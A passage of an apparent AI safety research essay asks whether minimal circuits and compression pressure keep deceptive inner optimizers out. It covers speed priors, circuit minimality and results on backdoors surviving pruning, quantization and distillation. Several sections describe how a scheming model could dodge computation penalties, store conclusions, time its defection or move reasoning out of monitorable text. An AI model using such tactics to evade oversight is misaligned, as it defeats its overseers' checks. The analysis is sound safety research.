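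For circuits, $m$, $f$ and $l$ have to be numbers of gates, and the gates are in place before any input arrives. If a circuit reserves 100 gates for running each candidate, it is no smaller when the winner needs only 50. But reserving only 50 for every candidate would save about 50 million of the 120 million gates. Selection for size therefore strongly favors a small reserve, which limits how elaborate an unwanted policy can be, but it doesn't affect the choice among policies that fit within the reserve.

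The allowance also has to be large enough for the most demanding task. If that task takes 100 gates and an easier one takes 20, a policy for the easier task has 80 gates left over. The 2022 researcher noticed a similar problem with depth. A single task that requires a long chain of steps sets the depth of the whole circuit, and the parts that handle the other tasks can be anything that fits within that depth.

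### Searches that look for fast programs

The researcher first studied a simple search called dovetailing, which works even if some programs never stop. In each round, the search adds the next program from a list, usually ordered from short to long, and runs every program added so far for a fixed number of steps. It ends when a program produces a result that passes the test.

Suppose only two programs on the list can pass. Program 10 takes 1,000 steps and program 500 takes 20.

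| Steps per program in each round | Winner | Rounds | Steps in the whole search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | program 500 | 519 | about 135,000 |
| 3 | program 10 | 343 | about 177,000 |
| 100 | program 10 | 19 | 19,000 |

The fastest of these searches returns the slower program. The search that finds the 20-step program takes about 116,000 more steps, so it is worth the extra time only if the circuit will run that program at least 119 times.

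The researcher hoped to find a mixture of speed and simplicity that is a fixed point, meaning that the best search under that preference applies the same preference to its candidates. As Hubinger had argued, fast searches tend to find simple programs. Simple searches also favour fast programs to some extent. The simplest way to try many programs is to run them side by side, since running them one after another would require knowing which ones never stop. Because the influence runs in both directions, such a fixed point might exist.

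To look for one, the researcher considered only dovetailers that differ in how many programs they add and how many steps they run per round. Even within this small family, the results were erratic. In the table, going from one step per round to three changes the winner from a 20-step program to a 1,000-step one, with nothing in between. The length of the search program also varies irregularly with the ratio, because 1 to 1 takes almost no bits to write down, while 100 to 99 takes about 13. The running time depends on where the solutions are on the list, which nobody knows in advance.

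The familiar theorems that guarantee fixed points require that a small change in the input produce a small change in the output. Here, a small change in the outer preference can make a completely different search the best one. For example, suppose the best search gives speed a weight of 0.8 whenever the outer preference gives it less than 0.5, and a weight of 0.2 otherwise. Then the best search never gives speed the same weight as the outer preference does, so there is no fixed point. The researcher found no way to show that a fixed point exists, but didn't prove that one is impossible.

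In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger considers the reply that speed may not be special in this respect, since the simplest search need not measure simplicity in the same way as the process that selected it. This is a fair defence of speed against simplicity, but it means that both preferences may fail to carry over to the searches they select.

Some searches do come with guarantees about speed. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a universal search for problems whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all programs at once and gives each a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length, like the phases behind Schmidhuber's speed prior. If a program of $|p|$ bits finds and checks a solution in $t$ steps, Levin's search finishes within about

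$$2^{|p|}\,t$$

steps, up to a constant factor. The factor $2^{|p|}$ doesn't grow with the problem. On larger and larger problems, the search is therefore slower than the best program by at most a constant factor.

That guarantee covers the time until a solution appears, not the speed of the program that supplies it. If one program has 10 bits and another has 25, the longer one finishes first only if it is more than $2^{15}=32{,}768$ times as fast. Levin's search still works when a strange program finishes first, because it checks the solution itself. A circuit that learns from examples can check that a policy fits those examples, but it can't check the policy's output on the new case, because if it could, it wouldn't need the policy.

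Marcus Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) comes closer to forwarding. The algorithm starts from a program that specifies the problem exactly, though perhaps very slowly. It searches for proofs that some other program $p$ always gives the same output as the specification and never takes longer than a bound $t_p(x)$ on input $x$. It then runs the program with the best proven bound. For every such $p$, the total time on input $x$ is at most

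$$5\,t_p(x)+d_p\,\tau_p(x)+c_p,$$

where $\tau_p(x)$ is the time needed to calculate the bound, and $d_p$ and $c_p$ don't depend on $x$. Leaving aside the time for calculating bounds, the algorithm is at most about five times slower than the fastest provably correct program once the inputs are large enough.

A search can therefore select for speed and also guarantee that the program it picks is correct on every input, including unfamiliar ones. But Hutter's algorithm needs an exact specification of the right output, and a task defined by examples doesn't have one. The constant $c_p$ also grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so a proof of 1,000 bits makes it larger than $2^{1000}$. This doesn't matter as inputs grow without limit, but a circuit handles inputs of one fixed size. The proof search also doesn't depend on the input, so the smallest circuit for the specified problem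 would leave it out.

### Small wholes with larger parts

A minimal circuit can contain parts that are not minimal, even in circuits of five gates, although an oversized part seems to make the whole circuit oversized too.

A full adder adds three bits, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and outputs a sum bit and a carry bit. The carry is 1 when at least two of the inputs are 1. In this example, a gate may compute any function of two bits. XOR, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ, therefore counts as one gate instead of the four used for the hallway lamp. *SAT-based Circuit Local Improvement* (Kulikov, Pechenev and Slezkin, 2021) gives five gates as the minimum for a full adder. Here are two ways to build one with five gates.

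| Gate | Ordinary version | Alternative version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a=x$ XOR $y$ | $a=x$ XOR $y$ |
| 2 | sum $=a$ XOR $z$ | sum $=a$ XOR $z$ |
| 3 | $b=x$ AND $y$ | $b=y$ XOR $z$ |
| 4 | $c=a$ AND $z$ | $c=a$ OR $b$ |
| 5 | carry $=b$ OR $c$ | carry $=c$ XOR sum |

In the alternative version, $c$ is 0 only if all three bits are equal. When they are equal, the carry equals the sum. Otherwise, the carry is the opposite of the sum, so the last gate gives the right answer in every case.

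In the ordinary version, the carry depends on four gates (1, 3, 4 and 5), which is also the minimum for a circuit that computes only the carry. Three gates have six inputs, and at least two of these take the outputs of the first two gates. That leaves at most four inputs for the three bits, so at most one bit can enter twice, and none of the few possible arrangements computes the carry. In the alternative version, the carry depends on all five gates. The whole circuit is still minimal, but the part that computes the carry has one more gate than it needs. This doesn't make the whole circuit larger, because the extra gate also produces the sum.

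A circuit built from minimal parts isn't necessarily minimal either. Five bits can be added with two full adders and a half adder, which adds two bits and takes two gates. Each piece is minimal, and together they have 12 gates, but Kulikov and colleagues report that the minimum is 11. Goncharov, Kulikov and Levtsov (2025) explain this kind of saving in *Smaller Circuits for Bit Addition*. A block can pass $p$ and $p$ XOR $q$ to the next block instead of the two bits $p$ and $q$. With this encoding, a pair of full adders takes eight gates instead of ten, and the whole circuit for 16 bits takes 59 instead of 63.

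In other cases, combining standard parts does give a minimal circuit. For example, the usual chain of one half adder and $n-1$ full adders, which has $5n-3$ gates, is a minimal circuit for adding two $n$-bit numbers. In general, one can't tell from the size of the parts whether the whole is minimal, or from the size of the whole whether the parts are.

Minimality does constrain parts in a weaker sense. If a smaller block of gates could supply the same signals to the rest of the circuit, swapping it in would make the whole circuit smaller. Kulikov and colleagues use this to improve circuits automatically. Their program goes through small blocks and uses a SAT solver, a program for logic problems, to check whether a smaller block can do the same job. It reduced a circuit for the five-bit sum from 12 gates to 11 in about seven seconds. But the replacement has to reproduce every signal that other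 gates use, not just the one output that interests us. The constraint also applies only to blocks of gates, and the policy in Hubinger's argument may be only a pattern of signals in a general-purpose part of the circuit, with no block corresponding to it.

Sharing can save much more than one gate. Multiplying a two-by-two table of numbers by a pair of numbers takes four multiplications, so doing this separately for two pairs takes eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do both with seven. Each of the two results uses five of the seven, although four would be enough to compute either one alone. His method, applied repeatedly, multiplies two tables with 1,024 rows and columns using about 280 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion.

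*Quantum Mass Production Theorems* (Kretschmer, 2022) cites a 1974 theorem of Dietmar Uhlig showing that such savings are possible even for functions without a special algebraic structure. For any function of $n$ bits, a circuit with $O(2^n/n)$ gates can compute it on up to $2^{o(n/\log n)}$ separate inputs at once. By Shannon's result, almost every function already needs about that many gates for a single input, so *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting* (2024) describes the extra copies as "for free".

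Uhlig's trick is easiest to see with two inputs. Split the function's truth table into quarters $f_1,f_2,f_3,f_4$ according to the first two bits of the input. Then build five circuits, each about a quarter of the full size, for

$$f_1,\quad f_1\oplus f_2,\quad f_2\oplus f_3,\quad f_3\oplus f_4,\quad f_4,$$

where $\oplus$ is XOR. Combining the first two gives $f_2$, because the two copies of $f_1$ cancel. Combining the last three also gives $f_2$. In general, one can obtain any quarter either from circuits at the start of the row or from circuits at the end. If one input falls in $f_2$ and the other in $f_3$, the first input uses the first two circuits and the second uses the last two. The same division works for every pair of quarters, so no circuit ever has to handle both inputs. This takes five quarter-size circuits instead of eight, plus some gates for routing, and cutting the table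 more finely reduces the overhead further.

In such a circuit, the inputs determine which gates compute the first answer, and most of those gates compute mixtures of pieces of the original function rather than any single piece. A minimal circuit for many tasks could be similarly intertwined, with no separate part for each task whose size one could compare with the minimum for that task. None of these examples contains an optimizer. They refute only the inference that a minimal circuit must have minimal parts, which would have been useful in a proof of forwarding.

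### Forbidding shared gates

The 2022 researcher tried to restore that inference by banning fan-out, so that each gate can send its output to only one place. The circuit's inputs can still go to any number of gates. Such a circuit is shaped like a tree. According to the researcher's proof sketch, a tree can't share gates between tasks, so it must contain a separate subtree for each task. If one subtree were larger than necessary, the whole tree would be too.

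But a tree can share gates between tasks. Consider

$$x\ \text{AND}\ (\text{if } s \text{ then } y \text{ else } z).$$

The task is to compute $x$ AND $y$ when $s$ is 1, and $x$ AND $z$ when $s$ is 0. With AND, OR and NOT gates, four gates choose between $y$ and $z$, and a fifth combines the result with $x$. The fifth gate serves both tasks, although no gate's output goes to two places. A tree with a separate AND gate for each task would have six gates.

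A smaller example also contradicts the sketch's conclusion. Suppose that in one task $x$ and $z$ both vary and the right output is $x$ AND $z$. In the other task, $x$ is always 1 and the right output is $z$. One AND gate handles both tasks, and no smaller circuit can, but a wire from $z$ is enough for the second task alone. The smallest tree for both tasks is therefore larger than the second task requires, so the preference for small trees doesn't forward in the sense the researcher wanted.

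Even perfect forwarding would not have prevented the failure in the invoice example. The four-gate circuit for the three offices has no fan-out, so it is also a smallest tree. In York it acts like a bare wire from the signature bit, and no circuit for York's training invoices could be smaller. But a wire from the delivery bit is equally small, so minimizing size does not favor the right wire. Forwarding helps only when the policy people want is smaller than the harmful ones.

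Trees can also need many more gates than ordinary circuits. V. M. Khrapchenko proved in 1971 that a tree of AND, OR and NOT gates for the parity of $n$ bits has to read its inputs at least $n^2$ times. For 16 switches, this means at least 255 gates, while an ordinary circuit needs 60. The increase would be far larger for an inner search, because every place that uses the search's result would need its own copy of the search. With 100 such places, a search of 120 million gates would grow to 12 billion. The restriction may prevent bad policies mainly by making inner search too large to be practical.

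The researcher also worried that the preference favours lookup tables and might rule out generalisation. If a circuit evaluates several hypotheses side by side and then picks one, every extra hypothesis enlarges the tree. One could let the model share results and penalise it as if it had not, but the researcher saw no easy way to do this for a neural network, whose parts don't correspond neatly to gates.

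### Charging for the winner directly

Since the winner's running time is a small part of the total, one could make time spent on the rest of the search count for less. The researcher proposed giving the model a box that accepts a program, runs it on a fixed training set and returns the average error. Time inside the box would count for less than time outside it. The model could not use the box to run the winner on the new case, because the box would return only an average over many examples.

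With the earlier figures and a discount of 99%, running and scoring a candidate takes 1.1 steps instead of 110, but generating it still takes 10. The whole search takes about 11.1 million steps, of which the winner still accounts for 100. Even if the box took no steps, the total would fall only to about 10 million. The discount could even make matters worse, as the researcher recognised, because most of the steps would then go to generating candidates rather than running them. That would replace at least some pressure towards candidates that run quickly with pressure towards candidates that are quick to write down, which are probably the simple ones.

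The box has other problems. A model could encode unrelated calculations as programs to be scored, which would reduce the penalty on them too. If the box carried no penalty at all, any further search inside it would also go unpenalised, so the proposal only partly reduces the penalty at each level. Someone also has to provide the training sets. This is easy when a task consists of known subtasks, but nobody may know how to divide a natural task correctly.

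Another proposal was to make the model search openly. The model would have two outputs. The first would indicate whether it is answering directly or searching. The second would be either the answer or, if it is searching, a program that receives the original input and has the same two options. Eventually some program answers directly, and only that program's running time counts. The hope was that the model would search openly because a hidden search would add to the counted running time and an open one would not.

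This scheme depends on what information the model is given when it writes the next program. If it is given the original input, it can compute the answer without penalty and write a program that merely prints it. The penalty then applies to a program that does almost nothing. If the model is given no information about the input, it can't adapt the program to the problem, and adapting was the reason to search. The researcher did not find a suitable amount of information between these extremes.

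The upper levels could also use unlimited computation, because the penalty doesn't apply to them. A mild penalty on them would favor searching fewer kinds of program, which might exclude the fast ones. The researcher thought this left an easier version of the problem, in which each level only has to keep the fast programs within reach of the next, but nobody has solved that version either.

Another proposal, from December 2022, would estimate the winner's running time without reading any code. Suppose a model takes 1,000,100 steps on a task, and the last 100 are the winner's final run. One would train copies of the model to perform as well as possible under shorter and shorter time limits. Once the limit cuts off the winner, a copy should output the best result it had before. Once the limit also cuts into the work on that earlier result, the output should change again. This second change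 marks where the winner started, so one can find the winner's 100 steps by subtraction and penalise only those.

Its author presented this as a theoretical possibility rather than a practical method, because every training step would require several extra training runs. The approach also assumes that the copies search in the same order as the original. If the model switches back and forth between candidates, as a dovetailer does, the winner has no single starting point. A deceptive policy could even divide its work so that the last piece looks like a separate, very fast program, and the penalty would then not apply to the earlier work. The author suggested varying the time limits at random to expose this, but didn't want to depend on outwitting a deceptive model.

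### Culprit or bystander

In 2021, Christiano restated the question from *Open question*, asking whether the search for minimal circuits itself causes deception or is always "an innocent bystander". In Hubinger's argument it seems to be a bystander, because the bad policy comes from the search inside the circuit.

If the search for small circuits is itself safe, it may still be usable. Christiano imagined a method that divides a model into two parts and penalises one of them heavily for computation. He supposed that this method allows the model to search as well as any other method and never produces deception, and he called it a "safe" search. Hubinger's argument is still a problem for it, because a model $M$ found by safe search might run an unsafe search of its own. $M$ could look for a smaller model $X$ that does well on a small training set and use $X$ to make a forecast.

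His remedy works through how people evaluate $M$. Suppose the forecast is about the distant future, so nobody can check it directly, and a person judges it with help from AI.

1. $M$ offers a forecast $P$. The best evidence for it is that $X$ did well on the small training set and that $X$ predicts $P$.
2. $M$ could instead have used safe search to find another model, $X^*$, that also does well on the small training set. $X^*$ predicts $P^*$.
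3. A person who understands why safe search is better will trust $P^*$ more than $P$ when the two differ.
4. Training therefore rewards $M$ for using safe search internally.

Forwarding would then come from evaluators who know the reasons for preferring low computation and expect the model to take the same precautions as its designers. It would not have to follow from the preference itself. Christiano considered this natural, since a model whose internal work could go wrong should take the same care as people would.

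He had in mind a low-stakes setting, where a single bad answer does little harm and further training can correct the model. The remedy is less convincing when a single failure would be irreversible. It also does not push $M$ to change when $P$ and $P^*$ agree, unless the evaluator considers how $M$ found its forecast. A deceptive $X$ would try to agree with $X^*$ while anyone was checking. The evaluator therefore needs reliable information about the search inside $M$, which may be hard to get if the search is spread across a network's weights.

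The number of gates a safeguard needs also matters. Suppose a safe search would test every candidate policy in some additional situations, which raises the number of gates needed to score each one from 10 to 20. With a million candidates, the extra tests add ten million gates. If they never improve the score on the task, the smallest circuit leaves them out. In this case, selection for size doesn't create the bad policy, but it contributes by removing a safeguard that could have caught it. It may contribute more directly in the earlier example of the simulated person with steps to spare.

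Christiano's proposal addresses this by changing the score. If evaluators give better marks to forecasts from a safe search, a circuit needs the ten million gates to reach a high enough score. The marks have to depend on the precaution itself, however, because if a careless search can also reach the threshold, the preference for small circuits would still favour the smaller one.

Christiano thought it "totally unclear" whether anything like a speed prior could be applied at every level in this way, but he found it plausible enough that Hubinger's counterexample shouldn't deter researchers from such approaches. The proposal also assumes that a safe and competitive search exists for the outermost level, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

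## What follows for training under pressure to compress

Companies compress neural networks because smaller and faster models are cheaper to run. *Compression pressure* is any part of training that rewards a model for using fewer parameters, connections, bits or steps. If this pressure also kept unintended objectives out, companies would gain some safety from something they already do to save money. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) makes this point in favour of penalizing computation, because AI laboratories may need less persuading to do that than to adopt safety measures that only add costs. Whether compression would bring that safety depends partly on how closely a trained network resembles a minimal circuit.

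### Trained networks and minimal circuits

The removal argument works because every gate adds to a circuit's size, and ordinary training has no equivalent. An ordinary network performs the same multiplications on every input, whatever its weights are, so gradient descent would save no computation by setting every weight in an unwanted routine to zero. Many engineers use weight decay, which discourages large weights by pulling all weights slightly towards zero, but a small weight takes about as many gates as a large one.

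Networks also reuse their weights, as the Sokoban planners do. A language model applies the same weights to every word it reads, so a routine with a million weights performs about a billion multiplications on a 1,000-word text. Its weights still count only once toward a limit on the number of weights. Such a limit is therefore closer to a limit on program length than to a limit on gates, and the case for unintended optimizers is strongest for short programs.

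Training is also not equally likely to find every network of a given size. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* argued that the most important factor is how likely a function is under the random initial weights. In the theoretical limit of an infinitely wide network, gradient descent hardly changes the network's internal parts, so a fast routine that is rare among random networks would have almost no effect on the output.

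Engineers can remove surplus parts after training, but they can't count on reaching the smallest circuit. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) show that many versions of the problem of finding the smallest part of a trained network that reproduces its behaviour are NP-hard. Restricting the problem to shallow networks doesn't make it easy, and even approximate answers can be hard to find. An efficient method can find a "quasi-minimal" part, which contains at least one indispensable neuron and an unknown number of superfluous ones.

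A common test for unnecessary parts removes one unit at a time. Niels and Iván's *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a network with three units. The first does the whole task, the second always adds 1, and the third always subtracts 1. Removing only the second or only the third ruins the output, so the test counts all three as necessary, even though removing both together would do no harm. The same test would miss an idle routine whose parts cancel out in this way.

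### What each answer would justify

Suppose someone proved that minimal circuits contain no unintended optimizers. Trained networks are never exactly minimal, so the proof would be useful only with a margin. Let $s^*$ be the size of the smallest circuit for a task, and let $s^*+\delta$ be the size of the smallest one that contains an unintended optimizer. A circuit of size $s$ is then certain to be free of such optimizers if

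$$s<s^*+\delta.$$

A theorem about exactly minimal circuits would prove only that $\delta$ is at least one gate. In the electricity forecaster example, scheming added 7,049 gates to an honest circuit of 50,000. If scheming could not be added with fewer gates, any circuit less than 14% above the minimum would be safe. But if 24 gates were enough to redirect a planner that the task already needs, the margin would be 0.05%. Stronger compression would make networks safer to the extent that it brought them within the margin. Engineers could not confirm that a network was within it, because nobody can calculate $s^*$ for a realistic task.

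If minimal circuits can contain unintended optimizers, even perfect compression doesn't guarantee a model without one. Compression might still help against a deceptive model that works out on every input why it should cooperate, since an honest model doesn't need that computation. The honest model's advantage shrinks if the deceptive model has a memory. *Musings on the Speed Prior* notes that a deceptive model could store its conclusion about what its trainers want and look it up afterwards. If reaching the conclusion takes 6,000 steps and the model then handles a million inputs, this adds only 0.006 steps per input, plus the look-up. Checks for deception increase the honest model's advantage, because a deceptive model has to use computation to evade them.

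Compression can also remove a safeguard that training never exercises, such as the floor check in the dust-collecting robot example. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger guessed that favouring speed probably increases safety on balance. He also thought there was a reasonable chance it would make models less capable, and he was unsure whether favouring speed was the best use of whatever performance people would give up for safety.

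### What each kind of compression penalizes

The simplest kind of compression is to train a smaller network. Sparse training forces most weights to zero while the network learns, and pruning removes weights or whole units afterwards. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32. In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network, which is usually larger. Early exit lets a network answer from one of its middle layers. Engineers can also limit how much text a reasoning model writes before it answers.

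| Form | What it limits | Where the limit applies |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | weights and work per run | one size for all inputs, large enough for the hardest |
| Sparse training, pruning | connections or units | one size for all inputs |
| Quantization | bits per weight | the stored weights, whatever the input |
| Distillation | nothing unless the student is smaller | as for a smaller network |
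| Early exit | layers used | each input separately |
| Shorter reasoning | words written before the answer | the longest texts under a cap, every text under a penalty |

Quantization limits how much information a network can store but leaves the number of multiplications unchanged, so it does not directly penalize a routine that needs few weights and a lot of computation.

If the limit on computation is set by the hardest input, the network has spare capacity on easier ones. Suppose 90% of inputs are easy and take 200 units of computation, the rest take 1,000, and the network can use up to 1,000 on any input. It could spend another 300 units on scheming whenever the input is easy and still use only 500. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* therefore favors penalizing average computation. The honest network averages 280 units and the scheming one 550, so scheming nearly doubles the penalty.

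An average has a different weakness, which is that it gives little weight to rare scheming. If the scheming happens on one input in a million, it adds 0.0003 units to the average, and if it never happens in training, it adds nothing. Checking whether to scheme still adds to the average, but it may add little. A penalty on gate count would include the whole routine even if it never ran. The two penalties therefore cover different cases, and a designer worried about both cases would need both penalties.

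The same post discusses practical versions. One runs a small network several times on each problem, letting it use its earlier outputs as notes, and increases the number of runs until the results are good enough. This limit is coarse because runs come in whole numbers, so if an honest solution takes 3.1 runs, the network gets four and has 0.9 of a run to spare. Early exit allows finer steps, but a model that was already deceptive could leave an essential detail until a late layer to gain more time.

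Length limits on written reasoning can vary from problem to problem. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three training methods that shorten the reasoning of three models. Among the methods it describes, HAPO compares each answer with the shortest correct one found so far for that problem, so an easy problem isn't allowed as much reasoning as a hard one. Others set a length limit based on difficulty.

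These methods penalize only the steps the model writes down, so a length penalty could shift reasoning from the text into the network's internal computation, where nobody can read it. Earlier evidence was mixed. One group predicted that length penalties would make a model harder to monitor and confirmed this on toy tasks. Another found no consistent effect from a penalty on the number of words, but its models learned to reason in Chinese, presumably because counting words by spaces gives a low count for Chinese text. The penalty had therefore reduced the word count without necessarily reducing the reasoning. The 2026 comparison concludes, as its title indicates, that shortening is not always harmful.

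### Sparse networks that people can read

Interpretability researchers use "circuit" to mean the part of a neural network that performs a particular task, not a circuit of logic gates. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest part of each model that could do the task to a fixed standard. On average, these parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

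One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. A later layer finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. In tests, freezing everything outside such a circuit at its average value preserved performance on the task, and removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

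A researcher can check all nine connections and see that nothing there pursues a goal. This is weak evidence about minimal circuits, because closing a string hardly requires an optimizer. Sparse models are more promising as a tool for inspection. Gao and colleagues suggest training one alongside an existing model on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks.

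Readability depends on limiting connections while leaving plenty of units. When Gao and colleagues widened their networks and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the models became more capable and easier to understand. A minimal circuit instead saves gates by using one gate for several purposes, as the smallest circuits for adding bits do, which makes each gate harder to interpret. Limiting connections during training can therefore make an unwanted objective easier to find, but limiting units may hide it.

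Sparsely trained models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips handle dense tables of numbers much better than tables that are mostly zeros. Gao and colleagues don't expect these models to match the abilities of the most advanced systems.

### Whether implanted behaviours survive

In most experiments on hidden behaviour in compressed models, researchers implant a backdoor themselves, so they know what to look for. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) cites *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that implanted behaviours can survive safety training.

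Researchers reward an implanted behaviour directly, with examples of both the trigger and the response. If an inner optimizer arises in training, its eventual defection is never rewarded, because it doesn't happen during training. An implanted behaviour is also usually a fixed reaction that requires no planning. Compression might therefore keep the implanted behaviour and remove a planner with a goal, or do the opposite if the task needs the planner for other reasons.

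Pruning has mixed effects on implanted behaviours. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested five ways of pruning language models at up to 90% sparsity. Removing whole blocks of the network reduced one implanted behaviour, which stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, more than it reduced general ability. Removing individual weights across the whole network cut that behaviour's success rate to about 2%, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell to about 0.30, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. A second behaviour, which changed the sentiment of the output, persisted and sometimes grew stronger as the rest of the model deteriorated.

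There is less evidence on quantization. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports that an ordinary implanted behaviour in image classifiers kept a success rate close to 100% at every precision tested. It also shows that compression can activate a behaviour that was inactive in the original model, so testers need to examine the compressed version too.

In distillation, much depends on which of the teacher's outputs the student learns from. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained two teachers to refuse almost every request that contained a trigger. Students then learned from the teachers' responses to ordinary instructions, without any examples of the triggered behaviour. Some students trained on the teacher's text, while others learned to match the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every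 possible next word. The table gives the share of triggered requests that the students refused, for the most transferable of four triggers.

| Student | Teacher's text only | Teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same size as teacher (1.7 billion weights) | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen, smaller (0.6 billion) | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma, same size as teacher (4 billion) | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, smaller (2 billion) | 0.0% | 56.5% |

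The first column fits the removal argument, since a behaviour that never occurs in the data disappears. The second column shows that training doesn't reliably work this way. The refusals did not help match the teacher on ordinary instructions, so a minimal circuit would not have kept gates that only produced them. Mansurov and colleagues think text fails to transmit the behaviour because a rare conditional rule leaves the teacher's responses unchanged when the trigger is absent.

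The smaller students inherited less, but only the same-size students started from the same base model as their teachers. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of size from the effect of a shared starting point, so it is unclear whether the result supports compression.

Sumit and colleagues studied what happens when the trigger does occur in the data. They distilled teachers into smaller students using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger, then tested the students with both the real trigger and similar but meaningless strings. One group of Gemma students refused 79% of the requests with the real trigger, compared with nearly 100% for their teachers. Their refusals for the meaningless strings rose from 14% to 26%. These students kept most of the behaviour but were less precise about when to use it. This makes the behaviour easier to discover by accident and more likely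 to occur in normal use.

The opposite happened in other groups. When the trigger always came at the end of the prompt, the Llama students were much better than their teachers at distinguishing it from the meaningless strings. On a scale where 1 means refusing only for the real trigger, the students scored 0.91 and their teachers 0.29. Llama students trained on the same prompts without any teacher scored 0.89, so the students with teachers had learned the rule almost entirely from the 150 examples, and compression does not prevent a behaviour that the data reward.

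Distillation can also remove ability that a model has stopped showing. Researchers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" a skill, but further training often brings the skill back quickly. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), the removed skills included Korean and arithmetic. When a new network was trained to imitate the model after unlearning, the skill took substantially longer to restore. The new network had copied the model's current behaviour but not what remained of the skill. Distillation fits the removal argument better than pruning does, because the new network starts from random weights and training is less likely to build parts that never affect its outputs.

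### Side effects that nobody implanted

Experiments on emergent misalignment come closer to unintended objectives. A model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, although no training example contains those answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the severity of the effect, which appeared consistently only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Small models may therefore be less prone to it, but this doesn't show that compressing a large model would help, because models of different sizes can also differ in other ways.

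Pruning can reduce the effect if it removes the right weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers identified weights involved in the broader misbehaviour, deleted them, and then trained the model on the bad examples. The model still learned the narrow behaviour but spread it much less to other subjects. Removing weights found with one kind of bad example often also reduced the spread from another kind. Random pruning didn't reduce the spread, so the benefit came from the choice of weights rather than from having fewer of them.

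A student can also acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues took a teacher that strongly preferred a particular animal and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number, trained a student on the lists, and found that the student sometimes shared the preference. If an unintended objective could pass from teacher to student in this way, inspecting the distillation data would not reveal it.

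Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a common shortcut in training. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a correction to them that can use only a small number of independent directions. That number is called its rank. In one experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about preferences before training. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, the rate was 1.2% at rank 1, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Subliminal learning disappeared when training could change all the weights. At rank 32, it also largely disappeared when the test omitted the standard opening instructions seen in training.

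LoRA is a kind of compression pressure, since it limits how much a model can change. Nief and colleagues suggest that at some ranks the student matches the teacher's numbers with a solution that also involves the preference, while without the restriction it can match them without involving the preference. If so, the limited capacity causes the unintended trait, much as a minimal circuit may end up with an unwanted behaviour because one part serves two functions.

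The explanation is probably incomplete, because preferences also passed to students when training could change every weight of a small model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports this result and found that transfer was strongest between copies of the same model. In 97% of those runs, the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any comparison student did, and the median increase in those runs was 35 percentage points. Between models of different sizes, this happened in 18% of runs, with a median increase of 1.9 points. Distilling into a smaller model therefore weakens the effect considerably but does not always eliminate it.

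These traits are broad preferences that affect many outputs. A deceptive model's plan to defect might be more like the rare refusals, which hardly passed to the student through text. But the goal behind that plan could still influence ordinary word choices and pass to a student that way. None of these experiments used a teacher with a hidden long-term goal, so they don't show which is more likely.

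### Poorer generalization

Compression can also make a model fail on new inputs. In Hubinger's example of the bouncing spheres, the shortcut that causes the failure is checking only neighbouring spheres, which can save a lot of computation. A thousand spheres form 499,500 pairs, but if each has ten neighbours, the model tests only 5,000.

Gao and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a real model. One of their sparse models has to close nested lists with two brackets and simple lists with one. It does this with a circuit of seven units and four connections, which detects opening brackets and averages that signal over the whole text so far. In a long list the average falls, so the model closes a nested list with a single bracket. The researchers predicted this failure from the circuit and then confirmed it in the full model. Ordinary networks of similar ability failed in the same way, so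 sparsity did not cause the failure, though it made the shortcut visible.

*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* proposes testing models on varied inputs during training and keeping only the fast ones that generalize. A commenter replied that this doesn't address the main difficulty. If the fastest models are close to lookup tables, most of those that pass the extra test will be the same tables with just enough entries added to pass. The test would have to cover so many cases that a general rule takes less computation than adding entries.

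Hubinger gave a broader argument from double descent. In this pattern, as networks trained on the same data get larger, their performance on new inputs first improves, then gets worse, and then improves again. Performance is worst at about the size where the network first fits the training data perfectly, so choosing the smallest network that fits the data would mean choosing roughly the worst size.

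Curve fitting suggests why this happens. Suppose we have ten measurements with small errors. Only one curve with ten adjustable coefficients passes through all ten points, and it may have to swing wildly between them to reproduce the errors. With 100 coefficients, many curves pass through the points, and the fitting procedure can select a smooth one.

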